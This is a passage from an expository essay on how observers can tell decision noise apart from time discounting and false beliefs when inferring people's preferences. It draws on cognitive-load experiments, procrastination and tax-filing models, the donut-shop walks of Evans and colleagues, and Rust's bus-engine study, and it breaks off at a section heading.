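*Taxing executive processes does not necessarily increase impulsive decision making* (2010) reported a later experiment with a more demanding task. In it, 53 people made choices about delayed money with and without a generation task that placed heavy demands on working memory. The load made their choices less consistent but not generally more impulsive. This result supports the reanalysis with new data.

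### Later experiments with load

The dispute began with a method that estimated k and paid little attention to errors. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, estimated preferences and consistency together, so that either could account for a change in behaviour. Their participants made choices with and without an n-back task, in which people follow a sequence of items and report when the current one matches the one n steps earlier. In three experiments, on delayed rewards, risky choices and strategic interaction, the task mainly reduced consistency, both for groups and for individuals. This is the best evidence that the 2006 explanation holds beyond the original data, although preferences may also have changed somewhat.

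Other studies have found that load increases discounting, but most of them are open to the same objection. *Working memory and decision making in children with ADHD* reports that children with and without ADHD chose delayed rewards less often as the memory load increased, and that the effect was larger in those with ADHD. Choosing at random would also reduce delayed choices in any child who usually preferred to wait. If children with ADHD guessed more often under load, that alone could produce the larger effect.

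The effect also does not replicate reliably. In *Effects of Gratitude and Cognitive Load on Delay Discounting*, Mascioli (2023) ran two experiments in which participants completed a demanding task before answering questions about delayed money. The task increased the discount rate in the first experiment, but Mascioli found no effect in the second, which used a shorter version. Because the task came before the choices, the results may reflect fatigue more than the effect of a working memory that is busy during the choice.

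In *The effects of cognitive load and mindfulness meditation on decisions*, Bulla-Holthaus, Kairies-Schwarz and Mussio (2025) tested 246 students twice on choices between €42 today and a slightly larger sum four to eight weeks later. About half of the students had to remember a seven-digit number during the second round. Their heart rates rose more than those of the other students, which suggests that the task was demanding, but their time preferences did not change.

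But an unchanged average does not rule out a change in preferences. The largest reward for waiting eight weeks was only about €3, so many students may have preferred the money today. If so, random responding would have made them wait more often and could have hidden a rise in impatience. Suppose a group takes the immediate money 70% of the time without load. If load makes them impatient enough to prefer it 75% of the time, but also makes them answer 20% of the questions by coin flip, they will still take it 70% of the time.

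Noise may also cause discounting itself. Chen (2021), in *Cognitive Load and Discounting*, tested a theory that people seem impatient because their forecasts of future rewards are imprecise. As the theory predicts, participants were more impatient about gains than about losses, and load widened the difference. If this theory is right, load could cause a real increase in k without changing the person's underlying preference for early rewards.

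### Mice that changed both their preferences and their consistency

Noise and impatience can also change together. In *Sequential delay and probability discounting tasks in mice reveal anchoring effects*, Rojas, Curry-Pochy and colleagues (2022) trained 15 mice to choose between two squares on a touchscreen. One square delivered a small amount of a vanilla drink immediately, and the other delivered four times as much after a delay. In some sessions the delay rose in steps from 0 to 28 seconds, and in others it fell from 28 to 0.

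At first, the mice chose the large reward much more often when the session began with no delay than when it began with a long one. This effect of order had disappeared by the end of training, after three rounds of each schedule.

Rojas and colleagues fitted an exponential discount rate, k, and softmax consistency, β, together. In the first round, the mice had a higher k and a lower β when the delays started long, so they seemed both more impatient and noisier. Over the three rounds of that schedule, k fell and β rose. An analysis without β would have attributed the whole change to impatience.

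In the first round, the mice took the large reward less often, even in trials with no delay, if the session had begun with long delays. A high k can't explain the effect in the no-delay trials, but random choice or habit could. By the time the delay reached zero, the mice had spent most of the session in conditions that favoured the small reward, and some may have kept pressing the same square out of habit. A softmax model treats such a habit as noise, even though it consistently biases choices in one direction.

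The mice then did a similar task in which the large reward came immediately but only with some probability. Rojas and colleagues concluded that the value the mice gave to uncertain rewards was fairly stable and that changes in consistency explained most of the variation. The contrast with the delay task is less sharp than this suggests, because they also found differences in how steeply the mice discounted uncertain rewards, especially in the second round.

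They interpret much of the noise as exploration, with the mice trying both options to learn how the task worked. In support of this, experienced mice took longer over harder choices, and changes in how much the mice moved around the chamber did not track changes in their choices. If that is right, some apparent mistakes were useful, because a mouse that never tried the less attractive square would not discover that the delay had changed.

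People show a similar pattern with practice. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* fitted k and β to repeated choices between immediate and delayed money. As participants gained experience, their choices became more consistent and their discount rates fell. A reported discount rate may therefore depend on how much practice people have had, even when the model allows for noise.

### Questions that would have helped

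The original experiment always paired an immediate sum with a larger delayed one. Adding questions with no delay, such as a choice between $550 today and $1,600 today, would have measured random responding directly. Someone who answers 20% of these by coin flip takes the smaller sum 10% of the time, whatever their discount rate k. If the memory load raised that figure, the researchers could have allowed for it when estimating k.

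They could also have used two sets of offers, one in which people usually wait and one in which they usually take the immediate money. Greater impatience would raise the share of immediate choices in both sets. Answering 20% of the questions at random would raise that share from 25% to 30% in the first set and lower it from 75% to 70% in the second.

Neither addition would show why people had become less consistent. A participant trying to remember five digits may find it harder to compare the offers, or may care less about them for the moment. We can't tell from the answers alone whether β is lower or the utilities are smaller. Franco-Watkins and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether people would answer at random if something important to them were at stake.

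Comparing load with no load also doesn't show how much noise the control condition contained. If people in that condition answered 10% of the questions by coin flip, they would have taken the immediate money 22% of the time without those flips, instead of 25%, and the control estimate of k was probably too high as well. The same bias could affect comparisons between groups. Hinson and colleagues found steeper discounting among participants with poor executive function. But if those participants answered less carefully and most people preferred to wait, their estimated discount rates would have been higher even if they were no more impatient than the others.

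## The person who leaves a task until the deadline

In the memory experiments each choice was separate, so an observer could look for noise by counting the answers that broke a person's pattern. But a person who puts off a task faces the same decision every day and chooses to wait each time until the deadline. If they wanted the task done, every day of waiting looks like a mistake, and an observer can attribute all of these mistakes to noise or to discounting.

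### Eight days of waiting

The textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* works through an example in which a person has ten days for a task. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, and the reward arrives the day after. Each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The person waits eight days and works on the ninth, which is the last chance to work because the tenth day is only for collecting the reward.

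The observer knows what working and waiting cost, and has to infer the rest from these prior probabilities:

| Unknown | Possible values | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Equal |
| Choice consistency, β | 0.1, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 10%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 30% |
| Discount rate, k | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | Equal |

A naive hyperbolic discounter can produce this record without making any random errors. Suppose k = 2 and the reward is 4. On the first day, working at once is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 to them. Working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, because the delay shrinks the cost of the work by more than it shrinks the reward, so they put it off. The comparison comes out the same way each day until day nine, which they don't foresee because they are naive. Day nine is the last day they can work. The reward has dropped to 3.2, and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 =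 0.07, which is slightly better than nothing, so they do it.

As in the gym example, exponential discounting can't explain this pattern. If we ignore the small penalty for waiting, working today is worth −1 + γR, where R is the reward, and working tomorrow is worth γ times that. A consistent exponential discounter therefore works on the first day or never.

### What two observers conclude

The textbook compares an observer who allows only for noise, and so fixes k at 0, with one who also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting.

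After eight days of waiting, the noise-only observer is almost certain that the reward is 0.5, less than the cost of the work, because a consistent person with a reward of 2 or more would have started on day one. This observer gives last-minute work a probability of 0.005. Almost all of that probability comes from people with a β of 1 or less, who choose nearly at random and would wait eight times in a row well under 1% of the time.

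The observer who allows for discounting gives last-minute work a probability of about 0.2. Under the 40 combinations of reward and discount rate, a perfectly consistent person would work on the first day in 24, on the last possible day in 4, and never in 12. Eight days of waiting rule out the 24, so the chance of last-minute work is roughly 4 in 16, or 0.25. Allowing for noisier people lowers this a little.

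When the person then does the work, the noise-only observer concludes that β is 1 or lower, since it has no other explanation for someone passing up a good option for eight days and then taking it. The expected reward rises from about 0.5 to nearly 5. This is close to the prior mean of 4.4, because a person who chooses almost at random reveals very little about what they want.

The other observer hardly changes their view of the noise. Almost all the probability moves to the four combinations that predict last-minute work: a reward of 4 with k = 2, and a reward of 6, 7 or 8 with k = 4. The observer still can't fully separate the reward from the discount rate, but both are clearly high.

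The observers disagree most about when the person will do a second task with the same costs and reward. The noise-only observer gives them about a 90% chance of finishing within three days and roughly one chance in 400 of leaving it until day nine. The discounting observer expects them to leave it until day nine again. Seeing the person do just one more task would therefore be strong evidence about which observer is right.

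Changing the date of the reward would also help. If the reward came on the same day as the work, then for the person with k = 2, working today would be worth 3 and working tomorrow just under 1, so they would stop procrastinating. The noise-only observer would expect the same erratic behaviour as before, because at k = 0 the date of the reward makes no difference.

### Waiting for an easier day

Both observers in the textbook know that doing the work lowers utility by exactly 1, whichever day it is done. With real tasks, the burden usually varies from day to day. Filing a tax return is less of a nuisance on a free Sunday than on a busy evening, so a patient person may wait for a better day. Economists call the benefit of keeping that possibility open the option value of waiting.

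In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) ask whether an analyst can infer people's time preferences only from when they finish a task. They use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which represents present bias as a factor that multiplies the value of everything after today. A factor of 1 means no present bias, and a lower factor means stronger bias.

In this model, a person has a fixed number of days to do a task and suffers a penalty for missing the deadline. Each day's payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution, independently of the other days. The person sees today's payoff but not tomorrow's, and does the task if today's payoff is better than the value of waiting. The analyst doesn't see the payoffs, but knows the exact probability that the person finishes on each day, given that they have not already finished. The person makes no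 mistakes, and the apparent noise in their behaviour comes from changes in circumstances that they can see and the analyst can't.

Heidhues and Strack first prove that this probability never falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's time preferences, because the person has less reason to wait for an easy day when fewer days are left. A rush at the end is therefore not evidence of present bias, although some researchers have treated it as evidence, for instance by classifying employees who choose a health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

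Their main theorem applies to any series of daily completion probabilities that never falls, combined with any discount factor and any present-bias factor. If the person is either sophisticated or fully naive, some distribution of payoffs makes them finish with exactly those probabilities. Completion times alone therefore do not even narrow down the discount factor or the present-bias factor.

A task that someone must do either today or tomorrow shows how this can happen. A person with no discounting and no present bias works today if today's cost is below the average cost. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average is 5 and they work today half the time. A person with a present-bias factor of 0.8 works today only if the cost is below 80% of the average. If their cost lies between 0 and 4 on half of all days and between 4 and 12 on the other half, evenly spread within each range,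 their average cost is also 5 and their cut-off is 4. They too work today half the time, because the different cost distribution exactly cancels the effect of their present bias.

The distributions can be standard ones. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person has 30 days to pay a parking fine, and the cost of paying follows a log-normal distribution. One version of this person has no present bias and a median cost of about 2.7. The other is sophisticated, with a present-bias factor of 0.8 and a median cost of about 1.6. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point every day, and if they reach the last day without paying, both pay with a probability of just over 73%. An analyst who assumes the wrong present bias will therefore also misjudge how much people dislike the task.

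### How the assumed distribution determines the answer

Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming a shape for the distribution. Heidhues and Strack tested the effect of this assumption by simulating a person who has five days to do a task and has no discounting or present bias. The true payoffs are uniformly distributed, or spread evenly over a range. Their unusually well-informed analyst knows the exact completion probabilities, the correct mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and that γ = 1. The analyst has to guess only the distribution's shape.

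| Assumed shape of the payoffs | Estimated present-bias factor |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63–0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56–0.57 |

The logistic row matters for reward inference generally because logistic shocks produce the softmax formula. An analyst who modelled this person's choice between working and waiting as softmax would infer substantial present bias, although the person has none.

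They could not detect the error from the fit, because the normal distribution, for example, reproduces the completion probabilities almost perfectly. More data might not help either. The estimates of the discount factor were still well below 1 with 30 or 60 days, and in a variant where the true factor was 0.9, they moved further from it as the number of days grew.

Knowing the mean and variance of the payoffs does not rule out a patient person if the penalty for missing the deadline is unknown. If someone does not discount, adding the same amount to every payoff and to the penalty does not change their choices, and neither does doubling them all. The analyst can therefore give the payoff distribution any mean and variance and still fit the data. The softmax model has the same scale problem, but here the analyst can also choose the zero point.

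The theorem depends on its setting. Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may be a major reason why people finish late, and that other kinds of data can reveal it. They also leave out forgetting, which is another explanation for paying a parking fine late. But most of their assumptions make the analyst's task easier. If the distribution of costs could change from day to day, an analyst could explain any pattern of completion, including one where people become less likely to finish as the deadline approaches.

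### Asking what the remaining task is worth

One remedy is to measure how people value a task while it is still undone, for example by asking them on different days what they would pay to have someone else file their tax return at once. Someone who is waiting for an easy day loses a chance with every day that passes, so the value of waiting should drop quickly towards the deadline. It should drop more slowly for someone who waits because later effort counts for less, since they have less to lose as the days run out.

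Heidhues and Strack worked out which time preferences fit such answers if the person is sophisticated and values money in proportion to its amount. For the simulated person in the table, five days of answers fit any present-bias factor between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the analyst knows that γ = 1. Twenty days of answers identify the factor tightly if the analyst knows γ from another source, but otherwise a factor as low as 0.84 still fits.

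In this model, nobody wants an earlier deadline, because it would leave fewer chances of an easy day. Even sophisticated people, who might be expected to want protection from their own delays, don't reveal themselves by asking for one. The students in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* did show a strong demand for self-imposed deadlines, so their tasks or costs must have differed from those in the model. The experiment also found fairly widespread present bias by fitting a simple model of when to stop waiting to the students' behaviour, so its estimates depend on that model's assumptions about the cost of time.

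### Twenty-two thousand tax returns

Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017), in *Procrastination in the Field*, estimated present bias from the dates on which 22,526 low-income people in Boston filed their taxes with free help between 2005 and 2008. None of them owed tax, and the average refund was about $1,420. Many filed early in the season. Filings then fell until about day 50 and rose again, with roughly 9% of people filing in the last seven days.

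In the model, filing has a fixed cost and brings the refund two weeks later by direct deposit or three weeks later by cheque. Random shocks change the appeal of filing and of waiting each day. The shocks follow an extreme value distribution with a noise scale of $1, so the difference between filing and waiting typically varies by only a dollar or two from day to day.

Martinez and colleagues first tried a model with steady discounting. Its best fit had a filing cost of $3.34 and a discount factor of 0.536 per day, which makes a $1,420 refund two weeks away worth 23 cents. Even with such extreme impatience, the model underestimated how many people would file in the last week, when about 82% more filed than it predicted.

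Martinez and colleagues then tried explanations without present bias. When they fixed γ at 0.99999 per day, a realistic interest rate, the model matched the rising chance of filing much better, but the filing cost had to be about $2,200. Adding more noise also helped. With a noise scale of $60 and γ at 0.99, the daily chance of filing rose from about 3% early in the season to nearly 40% at the end, much as it did in the data. They rejected this version as implausible because, ten days before the deadline, people would file only if that day were at least $210 better for filing than average, and these people earned about $9 an hour.

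The model with present bias used less extreme parameter values. With γ fixed at 0.99999 and the filing cost at $3, the estimated present-bias factor was 0.92. In the last week, the gap between the actual and predicted daily chance of filing fell from 16 percentage points to 5.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Martinez and colleagues assumed the shape and size of the shocks, the timing of the refund, the discount factor, the filing cost and full naivety, and estimated only one number. When they fixed the discount factor and the filing cost at other values, that number ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The overall likelihood was also slightly higher for the extremely impatient steady discounter than for the present-biased one, although the comparison is not quite fair, because the calculation for steady discounting used people's actual filing rates as their expectations and the one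 for present bias did not.

The better evidence comes from outside the filing dates. In 2008 the US government sent most of these people a one-off stimulus payment of $300 to $1,200. The date of the payment did not really depend on when they filed, but the tax authority's website gave the impression that it did. Recipients filed about two days earlier, close to what the present-biased model predicted, whereas someone with a discount factor of 0.536 would have ignored money so far away. Martinez and colleagues also had 1,114 of the filers choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Relative to the predictions of steady discounting, the 32% whose choices showed present bias filed later than the others.

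The published version, *Procrastination in the Field* (2023), concludes from these tests that a model without present bias mispredicts how people respond to new incentives. The tests are strong evidence against the person who values $1,420 at 23 cents. The case against the person with large daily shocks still depends mainly on whether a $210 swing is believable, a judgement about people's lives that we can't make from the filing dates.

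### When students think the reward arrives

The textbook example showed that the date of the reward can change whether someone procrastinates. Chebolu and Dayan (2024) found the same ambiguity in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, which used the records of 173 psychology students who had 16 weeks to take part in seven hours of experiments for course credit. Some finished early, some worked steadily and some left most of the hours until the end.

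Chebolu and Dayan simulated students who make softmax choices each week between working and doing something else. If the credit becomes rewarding only at the end of the semester, discounting at a constant rate is enough to make students put off the work. The reward comes on the same date whenever they work, so waiting postpones only the effort. With γ = 0.9 per week, the best plan was to leave the work until near the deadline. The simulated students delayed because they had planned to, not because they changed their minds.

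If students feel rewarded by the credit as soon as they complete the seven hours, the same discounting makes them work early, since that brings the reward forward. To explain late work in this case, Chebolu and Dayan let students discount effort more steeply than reward, with a discount factor of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for reward. In week 0 the students' best plan was to start in week 2, but by week 2 it was to start in week 4, and so on to the end of the semester. Chebolu and Dayan also modelled students who wait for an interesting experiment, which is similar to Heidhues and Strack's model of a person who waits for an easy day.

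The comparison with the real students was made by eye, so it does not show how many of them followed each route. Some told the original researchers that the consequences had felt too distant to motivate them early on, and others said they had signed up for studies that interested them. Asking people when they expect to feel the benefit, or what they plan to do next week, would give an observer information that is not in the dates of the work.

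### Separating steady discounting from present bias

The late-working students with γ = 0.9 had no present bias, which shows the danger of treating impatience as a single quantity. Yet many models of procrastination fix γ at 1 and attribute all impatience to present bias. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) works out what this misses when a person has to build up progress towards a goal by a deadline, such as 30 hours of exercise in a month. In this setting, doing a lot in one period takes disproportionately more effort than spreading it out, and the person is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

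In this model, a person who discounts steadily and has no present bias either finishes the task or never starts it. Someone with enough present bias may start and then quit. The lower γ is, the less present bias this takes.

The two also call for different help. People with a lower γ need smaller rewards at shorter intervals. People with strong present bias and a γ close to 1 do the most extra work for goals they will never reach, and Akagi and Kurashima warn that such goals are exploitative. Even a small change in γ, within the range that field studies report, can considerably change the best schedule of rewards. These results come from a model, and Akagi and Kurashima have not yet tested them on people.

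A two-period version of the model shows how an observer could confuse the two. Let the cost of work in each period be the square of the share of the task done, so that doing everything at once costs 1, and let the reward be 1.5, paid one period after the deadline. Compare two people:

- Ana has a present-bias factor of 0.7 and γ = 0.5.
- Ben has a present-bias factor of 0.35 and γ = 1.

In the first period, Ana and Ben both give next period's effort a weight of 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5 for Ana and 0.35 × 1 for Ben). The plan with the least weighted effort for each is to do 26% of the task now and the rest later, and the reward seems worth it to both. In the second period, finishing would take 0.55 units of effort. The reward is one period away, so it gets a weight of 0.35. Both quit because that makes it worth only 0.53.

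An analyst who assumes γ = 1 would attribute Ben's severe present bias to Ana. The analyst would also infer the reward less precisely, because Ben would behave this way for any reward between 0.74 and 1.57, whereas Ana would do so only for a reward between 1.48 and 1.57. Delaying the reward by one period would distinguish them, because Ana would never start the task while Ben would behave as before.

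## The diner who stops at the donut shop

A procrastinator faces the same two options every day, whereas someone choosing a route to a restaurant gets closer to some restaurants with each step. The route can therefore show where the person was heading even if they ended up somewhere else. Evans and colleagues used such walks to infer a diner's utilities, discounting and noise together.

### Two walks through the same streets

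The town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two equally good branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* gives the street plan. D1 is 4 steps from the start. A road in another direction passes the door of D2 after 5 steps and reaches the café after 7. A side road that turns off before D2 also leads to the café, but that route takes 9 steps from the start.

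Alice takes the short road towards the café and stops at D2. She should have gone to D1 if she wanted donuts, or kept walking if she wanted the café. Beth takes the side road and eats at the café, although the short road would have saved her two steps.

Evans and colleagues explain both walks with hyperbolic discounting. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which could represent how the food tastes and how the diner feels afterwards. Suppose the donut shop's rewards are 10 and then −10, the café's are −10 and then 18, and k = 1. Without discounting, the café is worth 8 in total and the donut shop is worth 0.

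At the start, the café is worth −10/8 + 18/9 = 0.75 to Alice and D1 is worth 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of D2, donuts are one step away and worth 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67, while the café is three steps away and worth −10/4 + 18/5 = 1.10, so she goes in for donuts.

### Naive and sophisticated planning

Beth can have exactly the same utilities and discount rate as Alice. She takes a different route because she is sophisticated and Alice is naive. Evans and colleagues describe both with one recursive formula for the value of making move a at location s:

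Value(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[Value(s′, a′, d + 1)].

Here d is the number of steps ahead that the diner is imagining, s′ and a′ are the next location and the next move, and E means an average over what might happen. To value a move, the diner does three things:

1. Discount the utility of the move itself according to its delay, d.
2. Predict which move they would make from the next location.
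3. Add the value of that move, which they work out in the same way with a delay of d + 1, and continue until the walk ends.

The diner then makes a softmax choice between the moves available now, for which d = 0.

Naive and sophisticated diners differ only in the second step. A naive diner predicts the next move with a delay of d + 1, which means judging the future options as they look from here. A sophisticated diner predicts it with a delay of 0, as the options will look on the spot. For the choice at the door of D2, this gives different forecasts:

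| Point of view | Value of D2 | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, four steps earlier (Alice's forecast) | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| At the door (Beth's forecast) | 1.67 | 1.10 |

Alice expects to walk past D2. Beth expects to go in, so for her the short road leads to donuts, which are worth only 0.24 from the start. D1 is worth 0.33, and reaching the café by the side road is worth −10/10 + 18/11 = 0.64, so she takes the side road. If the side road were closed, she would go to D1, even though the café would give her more utility in total.

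The distinction comes from economics. According to the lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), O'Donoghue and Rabin applied it in 1999 to people with present bias. Evans and colleagues allow for both types and for diners who don't discount at all, but they had to write each type into the model by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) later investigated whether an algorithm could learn such biases from data.

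### What Alice's walk reveals

Suppose the observer knows that Alice is familiar with all the restaurants. Under the model of Evans and colleagues, her walk implies that she either has very high decision noise or is a naive discounter. If she is naive, the café must have a higher utility than donuts, because otherwise she would have gone straight to D1. But the café's utility can't be much higher, because then she would have walked past D2.

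With the numbers above, these two conditions put the café's later reward between 14.3 and 20.8. The range depends on the discount rate, as the table shows for both diners.

| k | Café's later reward if Alice stops at D2 | Café's later reward if Beth takes the side road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.4 to 11.8 | 11.6 to 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 to 17.0 | 14.4 to 17.0 |
| 1 | 14.3 to 20.8 | 15.8 to 20.8 |
| 2 | 14.8 to 24.9 | 16.7 to 24.9 |

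A more impatient diner gives in to donuts even when the café is worth a lot more, so a higher k is consistent with a higher utility for the café. One walk can't determine k or the utility separately. Evans and colleagues found the same relationship for Beth. If the café has a low utility, no discount rate explains her route, because she would have gone straight to a donut shop. If its utility is very high relative to k, she could have taken the short road without giving in.

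The noise explanation has a similar gap. Because the two donut shops are identical, a donut lover who goes to D2 instead of D1 only walks one extra step. If each step lowers utility by 0.1, a softmax chooser deciding between the shops would pick D2 48% of the time with β = 1, and less than 1% of the time with β = 50. So whether Alice's walk requires unusually high noise depends on how much she dislikes walking.

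### Donuts twice and the café once

Evans and colleagues then considered a diner over three episodes. The diner eats donuts in the first and third episodes and takes Beth's route to the café in the second. Between episodes, Evans and colleagues closed a road and added a third donut shop.

An observer who only counted meals would conclude that the diner prefers donuts. A model without time inconsistency gives the same result. It can only account for the café visit as noise, which also makes its predictions of the diner's future choices vague.

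The model with discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. On this account, the diner ate donuts when temptation was hard to avoid and took a detour when one was available. The route to the café is stronger evidence than the number of meals, because a consistent donut lover would have had no reason to take it.

But 0.59 is not far from even, and it rises as high noise becomes less likely in the prior. A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose café lovers and donut lovers are equally common, and make these assumptions about them:

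- A noisy diner picks their favourite food two times out of three. Noisy donut lovers would then produce the sequence donut, café, donut with a probability of 15%, and noisy café lovers with a probability of 7%.
- A consistent donut lover never produces it.
- A consistent café lover produces it only if their utilities and discount rate fall within a narrow range, which we take to be true of 10% of them.

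| Prior probability that the diner is noisy | Probability that the diner prefers the café |
|---|---|
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80% | 40% |

The diner behaves identically in all three rows, but in the last row the observer concludes that they prefer donuts.

Evans and colleagues chose a uniform prior over a bounded range for each parameter, and the width of that range affects the result. If β is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, there is a 10% chance that it is below 1, but if the range extends to 100, the chance is only 1%. The figure of 0.59 therefore depends partly on where they set the limits. Data on how often this diner makes mistakes when no temptation is involved would give the observer a better basis for the prior.

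### When the diner may be mistaken about the restaurants

So far the observer has assumed that the diner knows which restaurants exist and which are open. Without this assumption, a false belief can explain both walks with no discounting and little noise. If Alice prefers donuts and doesn't know that D1 is open, she will walk to D2 because it is the nearest donut shop she knows is open. Her preference for donuts is then the opposite of the preference that naive discounting implies.

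Beth's side road runs past the noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles, discovered her mistake and carried on to the café.

To include such cases, Evans and colleagues give the diner a probability for each possible state of the restaurants. The diner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation and chooses moves by their average value. The observer must then infer the diner's beliefs along with everything else. In Beth's case, the inferred belief and utility depend on each other. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she thought the shop was closed.

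Evans points out in the 2015 doctoral thesis *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* that the mere possibility of false beliefs makes preferences harder to infer. Even if Alice knows the town perfectly, an observer who is unsure of this must still take seriously the explanation that she loves donuts.

One remedy is to ask Alice at the start where she plans to eat. A naive discounter would name the café, while someone who had overlooked D1 would name D2. Another is to tell her about D1. If she has been walking to D2 because she didn't know about D1, she should switch to D1, but if she is a naive discounter, the information won't change where she goes.

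Repeated walks could help in the same way, since a misinformed diner would probably discover D1 eventually. But the observer would then have to infer preferences from behaviour that changes as the diner learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem for people who choose badly at first and improve with experience. They prove that some methods of inferring preferences have guarantees in this setting, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

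### How people explained the walks

Evans and colleagues tested their model by showing people the walks and asking how they interpreted them. The researchers assumed that people are good at judging what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the diner was familiar with the restaurants, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. For Alice's walk, the explanation with the highest average rating was that donuts had tempted her, ahead of wanting variety, preferring donuts and the café being too far away. For Beth's walk, it was that she was avoiding temptation, ahead of wanting variety, enjoying a longer walk and wanting to try the noodle shop.

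This shows that people readily explain such routes by temptation if they already believe that the diner prefers the café. It is less informative about the choice between discounting and noise, because the options did not include a careless mistake by the diner. Evans and colleagues picked the options from the most common explanations people wrote in a pilot study, so careless mistakes may not have occurred to many people.

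The second experiment removed the background information, so participants saw no earlier episodes and were not told that the diner knew the restaurants. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and forty explained Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other.

False beliefs and plain preferences were now more common explanations than temptation. One participant wrote that the diner "did not know there was a closer location". In the model, too, false beliefs and preferences scored higher than time inconsistency. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires. Even if the observer knows that Alice is naive, she would have gone somewhere else under most combinations of utilities. An ignorant donut lover would take Alice's route under a much wider range of utilities.

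The people and the model agreed on which three categories scored highest. This is a lenient test, since the fourth was only for explanations that fit none of the others. The fall in support for temptation is more informative, because it shows that the judges' explanations depended heavily on what they thought the diner knew.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and judged whether the diner preferred the café or donuts. Of these, 27 (54%) chose the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agrees with their model, and report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points. But 7 points is one standard error for a sample of this size. The 95% margin is about 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be between 40% and 68%.

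If people inferred preferences by counting meals, almost everyone would have answered donuts, so the result still counts against that idea. It does not show that most people favour the café, and guessing would have produced much the same split.

The 54% is also not directly comparable with the model's 0.59, because the 54% is the share of people who gave a particular answer and the 0.59 is a degree of belief. If every participant had been 59% confident that the diner preferred the café and had given the answer they thought more likely, all 50 would have said the café.

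### Whether the judges could be wrong

Even perfect agreement with people's judgements would show only that the model infers diners' preferences as people do. Alice and Beth are invented, so nobody can check what they prefer. People could also misjudge real diners, and a model that matched their judgements would reproduce the mistakes. For example, people may be too ready to find a reason for behaviour that was partly random. If so, both they and a model with a low prior on noise would infer temptation too often.

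The judges' answers do support the weaker claim that an observer who allows only for noise leaves out explanations that ordinary people consider plausible. In the three-episode case, this omission can reverse the inferred preference. That is a good reason to include discounting and false beliefs among the possibilities, but the judges' agreement is poor evidence for any particular probability. Evans and colleagues name finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

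One alternative would be to predict what diners do next, as in the deadline example, where two observers disagreed about when the person would do a second task. If a real diner took the side road whenever it was open and ate donuts whenever it was closed, a model with sophisticated discounting would predict this better than one in which the café visits were noise.

But accurate predictions would not always identify the utilities. A consistent Alice would always take the same walk whether she had k = 0.5 and a later reward of 16 or k = 2 and a later reward of 20. A choice that does not involve the café would distinguish these cases. Suppose Alice could have something worth 5 at once or something worth 10 a step later. With k = 0.5, she would value the later reward at 6.67, so she would wait. With k = 2, she would value it at only 3.33, so she would take the 5.

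## The manager who replaces bus engines

Alice's walk was a single short sequence of choices. Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, left a much longer one, because every month he decided which buses should get a new or rebuilt engine. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) used ten years of his records to infer what old engines cost him and whether he took future costs into account. The records are evidence against extreme impatience, but only if the observer already has some idea of how running costs rise with mileage.

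### Ten years of monthly decisions

Rust had the records of 162 buses and concentrated on the 104 newest, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions. On average, Zurcher replaced an engine after more than five years and 200,000 miles. But he replaced one at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300, so he can't have been following a fixed mileage rule.

Each month in Rust's model, Zurcher can either keep the engine and pay a running cost that depends on its mileage, or pay for a replacement and reset the mileage to zero. The running cost includes his own estimate of the goodwill lost through breakdowns, which does not appear in any accounts. He chooses the option with the lower total cost, after discounting the costs of later months.

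Each option also has a cost that changes from month to month and that only Zurcher can see. For example, a component may have failed, or all the service bays may be full. Rust assumed that these hidden costs follow the distribution that produces softmax choice. In this model, the apparent noise in Zurcher's decisions comes from the hidden costs, not from error. Rust objected to the common practice of solving a model of optimal choice and then adding an error term, because this means assuming both that Zurcher chooses optimally and that he randomly fails to.

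The model treats the hidden costs as unrelated from one month to the next. Rust tested this by checking whether last month's decision helped predict this month's after accounting for mileage. It did for the 67 newest buses, though not clearly for the other 37. Some of the newer buses may have been in worse condition than others with the same mileage. If so, the model counted a lasting difference between buses as noise.

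### A patient Zurcher and an impatient one

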